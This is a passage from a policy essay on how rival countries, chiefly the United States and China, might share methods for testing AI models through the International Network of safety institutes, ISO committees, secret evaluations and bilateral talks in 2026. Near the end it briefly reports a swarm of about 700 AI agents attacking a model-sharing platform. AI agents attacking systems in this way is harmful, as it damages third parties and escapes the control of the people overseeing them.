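The Network would struggle to copy this without membership rules. The most useful Chinese institutes are also the closest to the state. The academy's ministry co-sponsored New IP, and the academy started the rival testing initiative at the ITU. An independent professor would be much easier to admit but couldn't commit any Chinese developer to anything. China might also refuse a lower tier than Kenya's.

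One obstacle has become smaller since 2024. Adan and colleagues noted that China had no official national AI safety institute, but in February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to such institutes abroad. The Network would now have an organization to contact.

### Separating findings from policy

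Another proposal is to let rivals work together on facts and leave the decisions to governments. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI did this when they declined to make policy recommendations in its first report. Adan and colleagues apply the same idea to the Network. They think it should help define a good safety framework but not weigh in on how much risk is acceptable, which is more a question of values than of evidence.

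In 2014 a UN forum adopted a common laboratory procedure for measuring cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions. It specifies details such as driving speeds and room temperature, and each government sets its own limits. China and Russia both belong to the agreement under which the forum adopted the procedure. SC 42 could likewise write a procedure for measuring how often a model gives dangerous help, and let each country set its own limit.

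But someone has to choose what to measure. A Chinese safety standard from 2024 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. The calculation is neutral, and an American laboratory could use it for questions about nerve agents, but in China the questions also cover threats to state power and the socialist system. If SC 42 adopted the method without the questions, a Chinese model could get a good safety score partly for refusing political questions.

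Governments also argue over findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its scientific chapters separate from a summary that governments approve line by line. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures from the summary that grouped countries by income and compared their emissions, because the grouping might have affected negotiations over who should make cuts. The figures stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the first report of the UN's AI panel did not establish the panel's independence.

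### A small group first, then ISO

Adan and colleagues also point out that the Network doesn't set standards itself but could speed up the bodies that do by building agreement among its members. The members would then take their agreed methods to ISO and IEC.

In the 1990s, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their separate rules for evaluating the security of computer products into one set, the Common Criteria. ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. China adopted the standard in 2001 and Russia soon afterwards, although neither was in the group that wrote it.

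The original countries recognize each other's certificates under a separate agreement, which other countries have since joined but China and Russia have not. A Russian laboratory can therefore use the same method as a French one, but other governments don't have to trust its results. Sharing methods while limiting the recognition of certificates seems sensible for AI too, because sharing a method is harmless but accepting a certificate requires trusting whoever issued it.

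The weakness of this arrangement is that the larger body may have little left to decide. The Common Criteria were already in use when ISO voted, and members who wanted a different approach would have had to persuade six governments to redo years of work. Microsoft's file format, which also arrived nearly finished, caused a bitter dispute. The arrangement works better if the small group brings its draft early, as Singapore seems to be doing with its SC 42 proposal on benchmarks and red teaming. A late draft may still be approved, but a country that feels cheated has less reason to use it.

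### Keeping dangerous material out of open committees

Some tests can't go to SC 42 in full under any arrangement. Adan and colleagues suggest that only institutes whose countries already share intelligence should share methods for evaluating national security risks. That group would be much smaller than the Network. Only four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to Five Eyes, the main English-speaking intelligence alliance.

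The United States has moved further in this direction. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models, and developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to them before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, while NIST, which writes most of the published guidance, only gives advice.

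Developers from rival countries can take part in a test even if its contents are secret. For years NIST has run a continuing evaluation of facial recognition. Developers send in their software, NIST runs it on photographs that it never releases, and it publishes the error rates. Russian and Chinese companies have scored among the best. Because the photographs stay secret, developers can't train their software on them.

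AI developers are unlikely to accept the same deal. A facial recognition company hands over a program that does one thing, whereas the trained parameters of a leading language model are worth billions of dollars. No Chinese or American developer would give them to an agency of the other country.

Each country could instead test its own models with secret questions and a shared public method. Their scores wouldn't be comparable, since one set of questions might be much harder. To adjust for this, both could also test the same open-weight model. Suppose it answers 40% of the American questions correctly and 60% of the Chinese ones. Then a Chinese model that scores 60% on the Chinese questions is probably about as capable as an American one that scores 40% on the American questions. The correction is rough because the two sets might cover different skills, and either government could lie about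 its results.

Secrecy also hides bad tests. People argued for years about the Data Encryption Standard because its design criteria were secret. Secrecy protects less than one might hope, since the Shanghai AI Lab has already published a test that covers chemical and biological weapons.

### What came of the US-China talks

The last arrangement is for the two main rivals to talk directly. Nuclear testing provides a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests, but they didn't trust each other's measurements. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its test sites and measure an explosion there. They compared methods without exchanging weapon designs, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, 16 years after signing it.

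Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't set one up, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the meeting had moved AI into a more practical framework for talks. In July the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments planned high-level consultations in September on common approaches to frontier model safety.

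The consultations took place on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said that the US-China dialogue on AI now existed. The US side proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations. Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, without much visible result.

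A summit in Washington followed a few days later. The United States and China agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but they reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

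In November, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the dialogue closest to standard-setting. The offer is striking because the United States belongs to the International Network, which has never invited China.

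No shared method seems to have come out of Shenzhen. The leaders' public positions remained far apart, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The clearest result was on military AI, where Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes beyond what Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it rests on one official's description.

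The incident channel is the most practical idea and needs little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it only requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If similar agents broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for an American government attack, and a quick message could prevent a dangerous mistake.

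Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Companies would usually know about an incident first, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector had no part in the plan. Earlier lines between the two governments have failed during crises. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

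Treasury and commerce officials run the talks alongside tariff negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also stop the exchange on testing. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, which China denied. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

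Bilateral talks between the United States and China leave out everyone else, including Russia and the EU. That makes agreement easier, but any testing method the two countries worked out would have no standing elsewhere until a body such as SC 42 adopted it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
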